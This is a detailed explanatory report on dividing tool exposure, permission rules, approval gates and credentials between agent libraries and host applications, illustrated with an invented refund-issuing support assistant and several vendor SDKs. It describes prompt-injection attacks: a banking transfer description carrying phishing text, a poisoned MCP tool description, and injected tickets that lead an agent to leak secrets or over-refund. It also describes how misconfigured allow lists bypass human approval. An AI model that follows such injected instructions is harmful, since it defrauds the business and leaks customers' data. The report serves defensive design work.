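# Who is responsible for an AI agent's tools, permissions and approvals: the agent library or the host application

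## How an AI agent runs inside an application

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The actions go through tools, which are functions or services that read data or change something, such as a database search or a request to a payment service. An agent often runs inside a larger program, the host application, which has the users, data, credentials and deployment settings. The application's developers can usually import an agent library (vendors also call these SDKs, frameworks or harnesses) instead of writing the code that connects the model to its tools. The library calls the model, reads the tool calls in its output and runs them.

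A model's output passes through the agent library and the host application before it has any real effect. These are often written by different organisations, and either could check what the agent is allowed to do. The dispute over who is responsible for an agent's tools, permissions and approvals is mostly about how to divide those checks between them.

This report uses the example of an invented company that sells kitchen equipment online. Its web application includes a customer-support assistant with four tools: `read_ticket` returns a customer's complaint, `search_orders` looks up purchases, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_email` answers the customer. This design is ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do, and Google has published an open-source support and returns agent, the subject of Help Net Security's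 *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026).

### The parts

The user is the customer typing into the support page. The host application is the company's web application, and the agent library is a package inside it. The model runs on a vendor's servers, and the library calls it over the network. The company's developers wrote the four tools, and each connects to a system that probably predates the assistant: the ticket database, the order database, the refund ledger or the mail service.

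Some tools run outside the host. For example, the company's courier might run a server that offers parcel tracking. The web application can connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking applications to external tools and data. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates one client, or connector, for each server, enforces security policy and handles the user's authorisation decisions. A server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. Real deployments can also involve separate authorisation servers and downstream databases and services, according to an article on MCP authorisation by the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The article notes that the trust relationships among these parties may cross organisational boundaries.

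### One tool call, from registration to result

A customer writes that a $149 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for the money back. The assistant reads the ticket, finds the order and then tries to issue a refund. That refund goes through these steps:

1. The host registers its tools with the library. A registration gives each tool a name, a plain-language description, a schema (a machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool takes and of what type) and the function to run.
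2. The library sends the names, descriptions and schemas to the model along with the conversation. The function's code stays behind. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's Claude models receive only the schema and, later, the result.
3. The model returns a structured request: a tool name and a set of arguments.
4. The library parses the request, finds the function registered under that name and runs it. If the library or the host has permission rules or an approval gate, they have to act at this moment, before the function starts.
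5. The function writes to the refund ledger using some credential, such as a database account or an API key. The model has no need to see that credential.
6. The library adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes the reply to the customer.

The request in step 3 might look like this:

```
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213", "amount": 149}}
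```

A model's tool request is only data. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." A control layer is possible because a program always sits between the request and its effect, and that program could refuse. The loop repeats as long as the model keeps requesting tools. One response can contain several requests, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes it will.

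For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and usually completes the work before the host receives anything. A check in step 4 would then come too late, so the host's main decision is whether to enable the tool. Tool calls also don't always come directly from a model turn. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a mode in which the model writes a JavaScript program that calls the tools. A provenance check, which verifies that a call came from the source it claims, has to allow for both direct calls and calls made by a program.

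### Why the arguments are untrusted input

The model produced the number 149 in that request after reading text that the customer wrote. The number may be wrong because the model made a mistake or because it followed an instruction in the ticket. The second case is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data it reads as instructions. This can happen because, according to Microsoft's documentation for a defence built into its own agent library, the model cannot tell an instruction from the developer apart from one inside data it was supposed to summarise.

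An attacker can be someone other than the person using the assistant. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe testing a deployed banking assistant by sending the target a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the description field. The attack took effect when the account holder asked about recent transactions, and the assistant's reply could then carry a phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for a company that sells protection against such attacks, and theirs was a proof of concept with no known victims, but the same route is plausible for any assistant that reads text from strangers. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated attack tools, includes a scenario similar to the support assistant. A third-party seller in a web shop submits a product review intended to make the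 buyer's agent email out the customer's account and order details. The scenario defines a goal for attack tools to attempt, but the paper's two case studies concern other applications, so it doesn't show how often such an attack works.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. SQL injection was a comparable problem in databases, where text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers largely know how to prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix, because a language model does not inherently separate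 commands from data.

In the safety guidance for its Agent Framework library, Microsoft tells developers to treat arguments from the model like user input to a web service. They should check the arguments against known-good values, enforce types and ranges, and never paste them into a database query. A schema can handle some of these checks, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema reliably. But a schema that specifies a number accepts a refund of 10,000 as well as one of 149, and only code that can look up the order can check which amount is correct.

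Sometimes it is better to remove an argument from a tool and have the host's code supply the value. For example, if the customer opened the ticket from an order page, the application already knows the order number. In that case, OpenAI recommends a refund function with no parameters, with the order number passed in by code. If the code also sets the amount, injected text could still trigger a refund, but it could no longer change which order is refunded or for how much.

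### Four decisions that people run together

An agent's "access to refunds" depends on four separate settings. Tool exposure determines whether the model is given `issue_refund` as a tool it can call. A permission rule determines whether a call with particular arguments may go ahead. An approval gate holds some calls for a person to approve or reject. The credential determines what the function can do to the ledger.

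Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, the description of an open-source agent runtime of that name, separate registering a capability from authorising a particular use of it. They treat the authorisation step as a function, which in simplified notation is:

$$d = D(t, a, s, p)$$

Here $t$ is the tool the model is trying to call, $a$ the arguments, $s$ the current state of the runtime and $p$ the policy in force. The decision $d$ is to allow the call, deny it or send it to the user or the host for confirmation. Exposure limits which tools can appear as $t$, while permission and approval are both outcomes of $D$. The function has no term for the credential, so even a correct $D$ can allow a harmless-looking call that then runs with far more power than anyone intended.

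A sensible configuration of the support assistant might look like this, with exposure being the list of rows itself:

| Tool | Calls the rules permit | Approval | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | The ticket now open | None | Read access to tickets |
| `search_orders` | Orders of the customer on the ticket | None | Database account limited to that customer's orders |
| `issue_refund` | That customer's orders, up to the price paid | Staff member, from $100 up | Account that can add refund entries to the ledger |
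| `send_email` | The address on the customer's account | None | Right to send from the support address |

Each of the following constructed cases breaks one of the four settings and leaves the other three intact.

Exposing a tool to the model can cause harm even when the rules deny calls to it. The courier's server offers twelve tools, and the host exposes all of them, although the assistant needs only parcel tracking and the rules deny the other eleven. One of those eleven has a description with a hidden instruction to put a certain payment link in every email. The library sends the descriptions to the model in step 2, before any tool is called. The model can follow the instruction without calling the denied tool, so the deny rule never applies, and the customer gets a phishing link from the company's real address. Jin and colleagues list this attack as tool poisoning. TechRepublic's *Microsoft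 Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports that Microsoft advises switching off "allow all" connections and enabling only the tools each agent needs. That would have helped here, but not if the instruction had been in the tracking tool's own description.

If exposure is restored and the rule that caps a refund at the price paid is dropped, a customer who bought a $15 whisk can use a ticket to persuade the assistant to refund $99. The refund goes through because the assistant is meant to have the tool, the amount is under the $100 approval threshold, and the ledger account exists to record refunds. Google's demonstration has the same flaw on a larger scale. In Help Net Security's account, a customer with a $149 order demands $10,000.

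Approval failures are different because they can happen even when every permission rule works correctly. The buyer of the $149 grinder lies about the damage to get a refund. The permission rule correctly allows it because the order is hers and the amount matches the price she paid. Only a person asking for a photograph would have caught the lie, but the developer forgot to require approval. That mistake is easy to make in Microsoft's Agent Framework, where tools run without approval unless the developer asks for it.

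The credential is easy to overlook when reviewing an agent's configuration. Suppose `search_orders` also accepts a free-text phrase and inserts it directly into the database query. The rule allows the call because the customer number is correct, and requiring a person to approve every lookup would be impractical. If the tool uses the narrow database account from the table, a malicious phrase can return only the attacker's own orders, but if it uses the connection shared with the rest of the web application, the phrase can retrieve other customers' records. `send_email` then sends those records to the attacker, whose address is on the account.

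### Security boundaries and the trusted computing base

Whether any of these settings provides real protection depends on what enforces it. A security boundary is one that an attacker or a faulty component cannot cross without defeating an enforced check. Microsoft gives the separation between the operating system's kernel and ordinary programs as the classic example in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws deserve a security update. It puts User Account Control, the Windows prompt for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change, in a weaker class called defence in depth. Such features help, but they may have limits by design, and Microsoft does not by default issue a security update when someone finds a way round them. An approval gate in an agent resembles that prompt, so the need for a person to click is not enough reason to assume that the gate is a security boundary.

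An instruction in the prompt, such as never to refund more than the order's value, is weaker still, because the attacker is trying to manipulate the model that has to enforce it. Google's design therefore puts its safeguards outside the model, and Help Net Security describes three. A gateway applies fixed rules such as transaction limits. A sandbox runs any code the model writes, with no network access and a five-second limit. Cryptographic signatures tie each change in the database to the agent that made it, so if someone edits a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert. The signature would presumably still be valid if someone tricked the agent into requesting $10,000, so the transaction limit has to stop that refund.

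The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly for a security claim to hold. The American standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines it as all the protection mechanisms, including hardware and firmware, that enforce a security policy. Jin and colleagues include the host application and the runtime's enforcement code, and assume that the operating system behaves as documented. They exclude model-generated plans, tool outputs and the descriptions that tool servers supply.

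Where a check runs determines how many components a claim about the agent depends on. For example, a check in the library's dispatch code might support the claim that the assistant never refunds more than the customer paid. The claim then depends on the library, the web application around it and every other package in the same process, since any of them could alter or bypass the check. If the ledger itself compares each refund with the order and rejects any excess, the claim depends only on the ledger and the order data, and the cap holds even if the library has bugs.

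### Imported library or installed agent

The description so far assumes that a company imports a library and builds an application around it, but many people use agents that come as finished programs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts libraries such as LangChain and LlamaIndex with installable agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot. With a library, the developer supplies the application and decides what privileges it has. An installable agent comes with the loop, the tools and the connections to the machine built in. It runs with the full privileges of whoever starts it, which can include access to the shell, files, browser and stored passwords.

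An installed agent combines the library and the host in one product. Its makers cannot leave permissions to a host developer because there isn't one, and the end user may not know that a permission decision exists. Zhang and colleagues add that every stage of such a program, from building the prompt to checking permissions, runs with the same privileges, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one stage from affecting the others. The whole program is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

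The same problem can affect a web application that loads its agent library into a process holding powerful credentials, but the company's developers can give that process less access from the start or move the refund tool into a separate service with its own account. The library's code doesn't determine which case applies. Jin and colleagues offer Agentao both as an interactive command-line program and as a component to embed in other applications, so the same permission code may be overseen by a professional developer in one deployment and only by the end user in another.

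## How a host selects tools, sets permissions and requires approval

The Claude Agent SDK lets a host application use Claude Code, Anthropic's installed coding agent, as a library. The SDK includes a copy of Claude Code, which runs as a separate process beside the host. The host sends it prompts, and Claude Code runs the loop and determines whether each tool call may go ahead, sometimes by requesting a decision from the host. If the kitchen-equipment company built its support assistant this way, it would have lists of tools, three kinds of permission rule, six permission modes, hooks and an approval callback to configure. One misplaced line in that configuration can determine whether a person reviews a $4,000 refund.

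### Hiding a tool and pre-approving it

The company writes its four tools as ordinary functions and groups them in an MCP server that runs inside the web application's process. If the developer names the server `support`, the refund tool's full name is `mcp__support__issue_refund`.

The SDK has separate options for exposure and permission. For the built-in tools, the `tools` option controls exposure, which Anthropic calls availability. The `allowedTools` option (`allowed_tools` in Python) affects permission only by approving calls to the listed tools in advance. Despite the option's name, a tool missing from the list stays available to the model, but calls to it need approval in some other way.

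This matters for a support assistant because the SDK comes with a coding agent's tools, including a shell and file access. If the developer lists the company's four tools in `allowedTools` and sets nothing else, the built-in tools stay visible to the model, and some of their calls need no approval in the default mode. Anthropic's examples are read-only shell commands and file reads inside the working directory. If that directory holds a configuration file with the database password, instructions hidden in a ticket could get the assistant to read the file and put its contents in an email. Setting `tools` to an empty list prevents this by removing the built-in tools.

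The effect of the `disallowedTools` option depends on how the developer writes the entry. A bare `Bash` removes the shell from the model's context, while `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell visible and denies only the commands that match.

Other libraries use the same words differently. In the SDK from Letta, a company that makes software for running agents, `allowedTools` controls which tools the session exposes, and approval is a separate setting, according to Letta's *Permissions*. Listing `issue_refund` there lets the model see the tool, while the same line in the Claude Agent SDK lets the tool run without giving the developer a chance to review its calls.

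### The order of the checks

When the model requests a tool, Anthropic's current documentation has Claude Code check the call in six steps. Any step can settle the matter, and most can also pass the call on:

1. **Hooks.** These are functions the host registers to run before a call. A hook can deny the call. If a hook returns "allow", the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** They come from `disallowedTools` or from a settings file. A match blocks the call in every permission mode.
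3. **Ask rules.** They come from settings files. A match sends the call to the host's approval callback, even if an allow rule also covers it.
4. **Permission mode.** This is a setting for the whole session, and some modes approve calls at this point.
5. **Allow rules.** They come from `allowedTools` and from settings files. A match approves the call.
6. **The approval callback.** If nothing has settled the call, Claude Code passes the tool's name and arguments to a host function called `canUseTool`, which returns "allow" or "deny".

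The modes differ mainly in how they handle calls that would otherwise need approval. `default` passes them to the allow rules and then the callback. `acceptEdits` approves file edits in the working directory, and `bypassPermissions` approves nearly everything that reaches step 4. `dontAsk` turns every request for approval into a denial, which suits an agent running unattended. `plan` is for drafting a plan before acting, so file edits go to the callback even when an allow rule covers them. In `auto`, a second model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests and allows or blocks them.

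Deny and ask rules come before allow rules, so a careless allow rule cannot override them. The callback comes last, and a developer would naturally use it for a test such as "ask a staff member from $100 up", but it only receives calls that no earlier step has approved or denied.

The documented order of permission checks has changed. In November 2025, Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* put allow rules ahead of ask rules. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed five steps with no separate step for ask rules, though its text said they came before the permission mode. It is unclear from these pages whether the software changed or only its description. If the software changed, refunds covered by both an allow rule and an ask rule would have run unattended in 2025 and gone to the callback in 2026.

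Docker Agent runs agents defined in configuration files. According to Docker's *Permissions*, it checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask, so an ask entry does not override a matching allow. If a developer allows a whole group of tools and then adds an ask entry for the dangerous one, Claude Code prompts for approval but Docker Agent does not.

### A $40 refund and a $4,000 refund

Two customers want their money back, one for a $40 kitchen scale and one for a $4,000 restaurant oven. Both bought what they say they bought, and the assistant requests the exact price each time. The company's policy is that a staff member approves refunds from $100 up. This constructed configuration implements it:

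```
const options = {
  tools: [],
  mcpServers: { support: supportServer },
  allowedTools: [
    "mcp__support__read_ticket",
    "mcp__support__search_orders",
    "mcp__support__send_email"
  ],
  hooks: {
    PreToolUse: [{
      matcher: "mcp__support__issue_refund",
      hooks: [checkPrice]
    }]
  },
  canUseTool: approveRefund
};
```

`checkPrice` looks up the order and denies any refund above the price paid. `approveRefund` allows a refund under $100 immediately and shows a larger one to a staff member. The host deliberately leaves the refund tool out of `allowedTools`.

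Now suppose that a developer adds `"mcp__support__issue_refund"` to that list and changes nothing else.

| Step | Refund tool not listed | Refund tool listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | `checkPrice` passes both refunds | `checkPrice` passes both refunds |
| Deny rules | No match | No match |
| Ask rules | No match | No match |
| Permission mode | `default` passes both on | `default` passes both on |
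| Allow rules | No match | Match: both refunds run |
| Callback | Code allows the $40; the $4,000 waits for a staff member | Never runs |

With the extra line, the $4,000 refund goes through without an error or a request for approval. The function meant to stop it is still in the code and looks as though it works. Testing with a small refund wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the $40 refund goes through without human approval under both configurations.

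Developers may add the line for innocent reasons. In its guide to custom tools, Anthropic tells them to list a tool's full name in `allowedTools` so that its calls run without a prompt. That is fine for the guide's example, a weather lookup. And if the host has no callback yet, the default mode denies calls that need approval. A developer who builds the refund tool first and sees its calls denied could easily list the tool to get it working, then write the callback later without removing the tool from the list.

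The wildcard `mcp__support__*` likewise pre-approves every tool on the company's server, including any added later. Setting the mode to `bypassPermissions` also skips the callback for both refunds, but does so at step 4. Anthropic warns that in this mode, an agent with only `Read` in `allowedTools` can still run shell commands and edit files.

### The warning about skipped callbacks

The TypeScript version of the SDK now checks for this mistake. It emits a process warning with the code `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED` when a host passes a callback together with settings that would approve calls before they reach the callback. Anthropic documents two triggers, `bypassPermissions` mode and an `allowedTools` entry consisting only of a tool's name. In the second case, the warning lists each such entry.

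The warning would fire for both the faulty refund configuration and the correct one, because both pre-approve tools by name and have a callback. The faulty version's warning would list four tools instead of three, and a developer who has seen the harmless warning every day for a month could plausibly miss the extra name.

The check also misses allow rules in settings files, the `acceptEdits` mode, and entries with a specifier, such as `Bash(ls *)`. The SDK emits the warning once, when it constructs the query, and doesn't block anything. To do more than log the warning, the company would have to write its own handler, which could listen for the warning's code and, for example, stop the host from starting if the list contains `issue_refund`.

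Several changes would send the $4,000 refund back to a person for approval. The simplest is to delete the entry from `allowedTools`. Adding an ask rule to a settings file that the SDK loads also works, because step 3 comes before step 5. With either change, both refunds reach the callback, which can still approve the small one in code.

The TypeScript SDK also lets the developer attach a policy of `always_ask` to a single tool, so that no entry in `allowedTools` can approve its calls. This is closer to what the company wants, because the requirement is attached to the refund tool and survives later edits to the list. But Anthropic notes several exceptions. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.301 ignore the policy. In `auto` mode, the reviewing model can approve the call before it reaches the callback, unless the developer also marks the tool as destructive. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the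 call reaches the callback on the company's own machines, but in a cloud session Claude Code approves it without the callback. The company therefore needs to test the policy in the environment where the assistant will run.

### Checks that run on every call

For calls that an allow rule or a mode would approve, Anthropic advises moving the check into the SDK's `PreToolUse` hook, which runs before the tool does. The hook can allow or deny a call, ask for approval, or defer the decision. It can also rewrite the arguments, so the company's hook could replace the amount in the model's call with the price in the order database.

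A filter called a matcher selects which hooks run, based only on the tool's name. Anthropic tells developers to examine the tool's arguments inside the hook, so the company has to check the $100 threshold in its own code. If several hooks return different answers, the most restrictive one applies. From most to least restrictive, the possible answers are to deny the call, defer it, ask for approval or allow it. The hooks run in parallel, so none can rely on another having finished.

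A broken hook is more troublesome. If the order database goes down and `checkPrice` throws an error, Claude Code by default emits a warning and passes the refund call on to the remaining steps. In the correct configuration, a $4,000 request would still reach the callback and a staff member. If the refund tool is on the allow list, the call runs without the price check or staff approval, so the error in `allowedTools` removes the backup for a failed hook as well as the approval step.

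If `checkPrice` hangs instead of crashing, Claude Code waits up to ten minutes by default and then blocks the call. A crash doesn't block the call unless the developer sets `onFailure` to `"block"`, which recent versions of the Python and TypeScript SDKs support. The setting has no effect if the hook catches its own error and returns an empty answer, because Claude Code treats that as no decision.

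Hooks with the same name can run at different points in different products. In Docker Agent, an ordinary `pre_tool_use` hook runs near the end of the sequence, and only for calls that need approval under the session's mode, so it doesn't run for calls covered by an allow rule. Docker provides a separate `tool_guard` hook for mandatory checks, which runs before the rules. Moving the refund check into a hook would therefore fix the Claude configuration, but it would fix the Docker one only if the developer used `tool_guard`.

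Hosts can also change the rules during a conversation. Anthropic suggests using the TypeScript method `applyFlagSettings()` to tighten permissions after the agent has read untrusted input, which the support assistant does as soon as it opens a ticket. However, new permission settings apply from the next turn, and one turn can include many model requests and tool calls. If the assistant reads the ticket and requests the refund in the same turn, the old rules still apply to the refund, so the stricter rule has to be in place from the start.

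### Waiting for a person

Once a call reaches a person, the run has to wait for a decision, possibly over a weekend. The Claude Agent SDK pauses execution until the callback returns, and Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* sets no time limit on the wait. But the web application's process may end before the decision arrives. For slow decisions, the guide recommends the "defer" answer, which lets the process exit and the saved session resume later. Only a hook can return "defer", so a company that expects staff to approve Friday's refunds on Monday needs part of its approval logic in a hook, even if the callback works perfectly.

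The OpenAI Agents SDK always handles a wait by ending the run early. The developer sets `needsApproval` on the tool, either to true or to a function that looks at the arguments. For the refund tool the whole threshold fits on one line:

```
needsApproval: async (_context, { amount }) => amount >= 100
```

According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the SDK evaluates the function just before the tool would run. For the $40 refund, the function returns false and the tool runs. For the $4,000 refund, the SDK records a pending approval, and at the end of that turn the run returns a list of interruptions and a state object. The host can save the state in a database, shut down, and load it again when the staff member has decided. The host then marks the item approved or rejected and resumes the run where it stopped.

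A run can pause for approval without a person seeing the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* includes sample code for a support agent that cancels orders. The code prints each pending cancellation to the console and approves it in the next statement. This demonstrates the mechanism, but a host that copied it would have an approval step with no reviewer. The guide allows "a person or policy" to make the decision, and the library does not choose which.

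Approvals can also last longer than the reviewer intended. According to OpenAI, an ordinary approval in its Python SDK covers one call, identified by its ID. But the host can mark an approval as permanent, and every later call to that tool in the same run then goes ahead without another prompt. If a staff member clicks "always approve" on a $149 refund, a $4,000 refund later in the run will be approved too. The decision is part of the saved state, so it survives the pause and the restart.

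The Claude Agent SDK can store such a decision for even longer. Its callback can return a suggested permission rule along with the approval, and Anthropic describes writing that rule to a local settings file so that future sessions skip the prompt for matching calls. If the stored rule names only the refund tool, one employee's click could put the application in the faulty configuration from the table for every customer whose session loads that file. The TypeScript warning would not catch this because it cannot detect rules in settings files. A company with an amount threshold probably shouldn't let its staff save approvals this way.

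A reviewer may want to change a call instead of accepting or refusing it. The Claude callback can return edited arguments, but the model receives only the tool's result and is not told about the edit. Suppose the staff member cuts the $4,000 refund to $400 because only a part was faulty. If `issue_refund` returns only "success", the assistant will tell the customer that $4,000 is on its way. The tool should therefore return the amount it paid.

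Long waits for approval create some ordinary software problems. Another employee may have refunded the oven by phone before Monday, so the refund function should check the order again when it runs. The company may also have changed its agent in the meantime, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run and, if necessary, installing two versions of the SDK side by side. It also warns that the saved state can include the application's own context data, so developers should keep secrets out of it. Whether the library should detect a forged approval in that state is a separate dispute. With Letta's SDK, a staff member's browser may disconnect while an approval is pending. The request can stay open on the server, but Letta says the host has to resume the conversation, look for pending requests and ask for them to be sent to the new session's callback.

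### What happens if the developer sets nothing

Defaults matter most to hosts whose developers never thought about permissions. As the refund example showed, Microsoft's Agent Framework runs every tool without approval unless the developer requires it. In Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service from Anthropic, the default depends on where a tool comes from. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, built-in tools default to `always_allow` and tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`. The policy system doesn't cover tools that the host runs itself, which Anthropic calls custom tools.

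| Library or service | If the developer sets nothing | Who must act for a call to wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK, host's own tools | `default` mode denies the call | Host developer supplies a callback and keeps the tool out of the allow rules |
| Claude Agent SDK, file reads in the working directory | The call runs | Host developer hides the tool or adds an ask rule or hook |
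| Anthropic's Managed Agents, built-in tools | The call runs | Host developer sets `always_ask` |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents, MCP tools | The session waits | Nobody; the host has to answer the request |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents, custom tools | The service sends the request to the host | Host developer writes the check |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework | The call runs | Host developer marks the tool as needing approval |
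| OpenAI's Agents SDK, function tools | No approval rule applies | Developer sets `needsApproval` on the tool, and the host handles the interruption |
| Letta's SDK | `standard` mode sends calls that need approval to the callback | Host developer supplies the callback |
| Docker Agent | Read-only tools run; other calls wait for the user | Nobody, unless someone has chosen a looser mode |

The host developer does most of the work. Even where a call waits for approval by default, the host usually has to provide the approval screen, the people to review the call, and their decision. The defaults also don't reflect how much damage a tool can do. In Managed Agents, a parcel-tracking lookup on the courier's MCP server waits for approval by default, while a built-in shell command runs immediately. The MCP default is still a sensible protection against changes by an outsider. Anthropic's reason for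 it is that a server's operator can add new tools at any time, and these should not start running unapproved.

If the company moved its assistant to Managed Agents and kept `issue_refund` in its own web application, the refund would be a custom tool, and setting every toolset to `always_ask` would not affect it. The service would send the host an event requesting the refund, and the host's code would decide whether to run it before returning a result. Even with the strictest service settings, refunds would have no approval check unless the host's code included one.

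Managed Agents also has an `auto` policy, under which the server evaluates each call and runs it, denies it or asks for approval. The server bases its decision partly on the user's intent, which it takes from the messages that the host posts. For the support assistant, those messages would contain text from customers. Anthropic warns that relaying untrusted input this way can lead the server to allow a call it would otherwise have denied, and advises `always_ask` for any tool that the end user shouldn't be able to run without review. No toolset uses `auto` unless the developer selects it.

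Docker Agent's runtime treats a tool as safe if its annotations mark it as read-only, and the historical default runs such tools without asking. Annotations normally come from whoever wrote the tool. Anthropic points out that they don't restrict what a tool does, so one marked read-only can still write to disk. If the courier's server mislabelled a tool that changes delivery addresses as read-only, a Docker Agent session with no chosen mode would apparently run it without asking, and the host developer's only mistake would be trusting the label.

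Splitting the assistant into several agents can also leave gaps in its checks. The company might have one agent that sorts incoming requests and passes refund cases to another. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, automatic checks on user input run only for the first agent in such a chain, and checks on tools run only on the tools they are attached to. In its guide, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Approval requests are less likely to be missed, because they return to the outer run even when they arise inside a nested agent. OpenAI also notes in the guide that applications built on the SDK do not inherit the automatic reviewer from Codex, its coding agent, so a developer used to Codex has to add an equivalent.

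Configuration files written by other people can set their own defaults. A Docker Agent file can declare any of four safety modes, including `autonomous`, which runs every call unless one of a few explicit rules or hooks intervenes. The user's settings take priority over the file's, but the file's mode applies if the user hasn't chosen one. Someone who downloads a support agent and starts it without reading the file could therefore be letting it run every tool without asking, because of a choice made by a third party rather than by the library's maker or the host's developer.

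## The view that the library supplies controls and the host sets policy

Most of the settings described in the previous section do nothing until a host developer fills them in. Some of the organisations behind agent libraries and protocols support this arrangement. They think a library should supply controls such as permission rules and approval gates, and the host should decide how to use them, because only the host knows enough to decide well.

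### What MCP asks of hosts

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." It adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". MCP only defines the messages that pass between a host and a tool server. When the courier's server receives a request to look up a parcel, it has no way to check whether a user approved the request. Adding a consent field to the message wouldn't help much, since a carelessly written host could fill it in automatically.

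The "must" in that sentence is lower-case, so it is not a formal requirement. The specification follows a convention from internet standards in which words like MUST and SHOULD have their formal meaning only in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD lets an implementor depart from the advice for a good reason. The overview's only capitalised instruction about consent is that implementors SHOULD build robust consent and authorisation flows.

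The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. The sentence was still there, in lower case, in Model Context Protocol's draft overview from two weeks earlier, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to it. The detailed duties are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which is part of the new version:

| Duty | Who has it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Get explicit consent before invoking any tool (overview) | Host | "must", lower case |
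| Have a human in the loop who can deny tool calls | No party named | SHOULD |
| Show which tools the model can see, and ask for confirmation | Application | SHOULD |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and show the arguments first | Client | SHOULD |
| Distrust a tool's annotations unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Server | MUST |

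Most of the binding duties fall on servers. A host could probably run every tool without asking anyone and still meet the capitalised requirements in this table. The overview calls for consent for "any tool", which would include `read_ticket`, but the security advice to clients calls for it only for "sensitive operations" and leaves the host to decide which operations are sensitive.

The support assistant's user is the customer, and a customer who has asked for a $4,000 refund will consent to it. The company needs an employee's consent instead. MCP's sentence on consent suits a user whose own files and accounts are at stake, such as someone using an assistant on a laptop. In a business application, the right approver may never see the conversation, and only the host can know who that is. This supports the view that hosts should set the policy, but it also means that a host could follow MCP's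 sentence exactly and still have no useful control over refunds.

### What Microsoft leaves to the developer

Microsoft says that its Agent Framework and application developers share responsibility for security. The framework provides "the building blocks", and developers have to validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools to suit their situation. The duties Microsoft lists are below, with invented examples of how neglecting each could affect the support assistant.

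| Duty left to the developer | Possible result of neglecting it |
|---|---|
| Validate the arguments that the model chooses | A refund exceeds the price paid |
| Decide which tools need approval | A $4,000 refund runs unattended |
| Keep untrusted text out of system messages, which carry the developer's own instructions | The model treats a customer's complaint as an order from the company |
| Vet extensions that add context or conversation history | A third-party memory add-on inserts its own system message |
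| Check the model's output before displaying or running it | A script hidden in a reply runs in an employee's browser |
| Secure stored sessions | Someone with access to the storage turns a customer's message into a system message |
| Keep sensitive data out of production logs | Customers' addresses end up in files that many employees can read |
| Limit the length of inputs and outputs and the rate of requests | One customer runs up a large bill for model use |
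| Manage authentication and encryption for outside services | The refund service's password crosses the network unprotected |

Microsoft says it sets no limits on length or request rates because the framework "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". This is fair, since a shop that answers forty tickets a day needs very different limits from an airline whose flights have just been cancelled.

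Microsoft sensibly suggests that developers decide which tools need approval by considering a tool's side effects, the sensitivity of its data, whether its action can be undone and how much it affects. It also says that tools which send communications should generally require approval, and that access to personal or financial data warrants it too. In the support assistant, `issue_refund` and `send_email` have side effects, and `read_ticket` and `search_orders` return personal data. Following this advice literally would make the assistant much less useful, because an employee would have to approve every step, including opening the ticket. The company can reasonably exempt three of the tools because it has restricted them in other ways, for example by allowing emails only to the address on the customer's account. Microsoft couldn't have known about those restrictions when it wrote the guidance.

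### Why the library cannot choose the policy

Whether a $149 refund should go ahead depends on facts outside the tool call. At the kitchen-equipment company, the accounts department might be able to cancel a refund until the bank transfer goes out that evening. Another company might sell its support software to hundreds of separate shops (tenants) that share one installation. One shop might allow automatic refunds up to $500 and another none at all, and no shop may see another's orders. The library receives the same tool name and arguments in all these cases. If its maker fixed one threshold for everyone, the library would block routine work in some applications and allow expensive mistakes in others.

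The argument shows that the host has to supply the facts and the limits, but not what the library should do when the host supplies neither. A tool call with no rule still either runs or doesn't, so the library's maker has to choose a default. Microsoft doesn't know the host's situation, which is a reason to set no rate limit but not to run every tool without approval. The framework could instead require the developer to specify whether a tool needs approval before it can be registered. The host would have just as much authority over the policy, and nobody could skip the decision by accident.

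#### Mechanism and policy in Hydra

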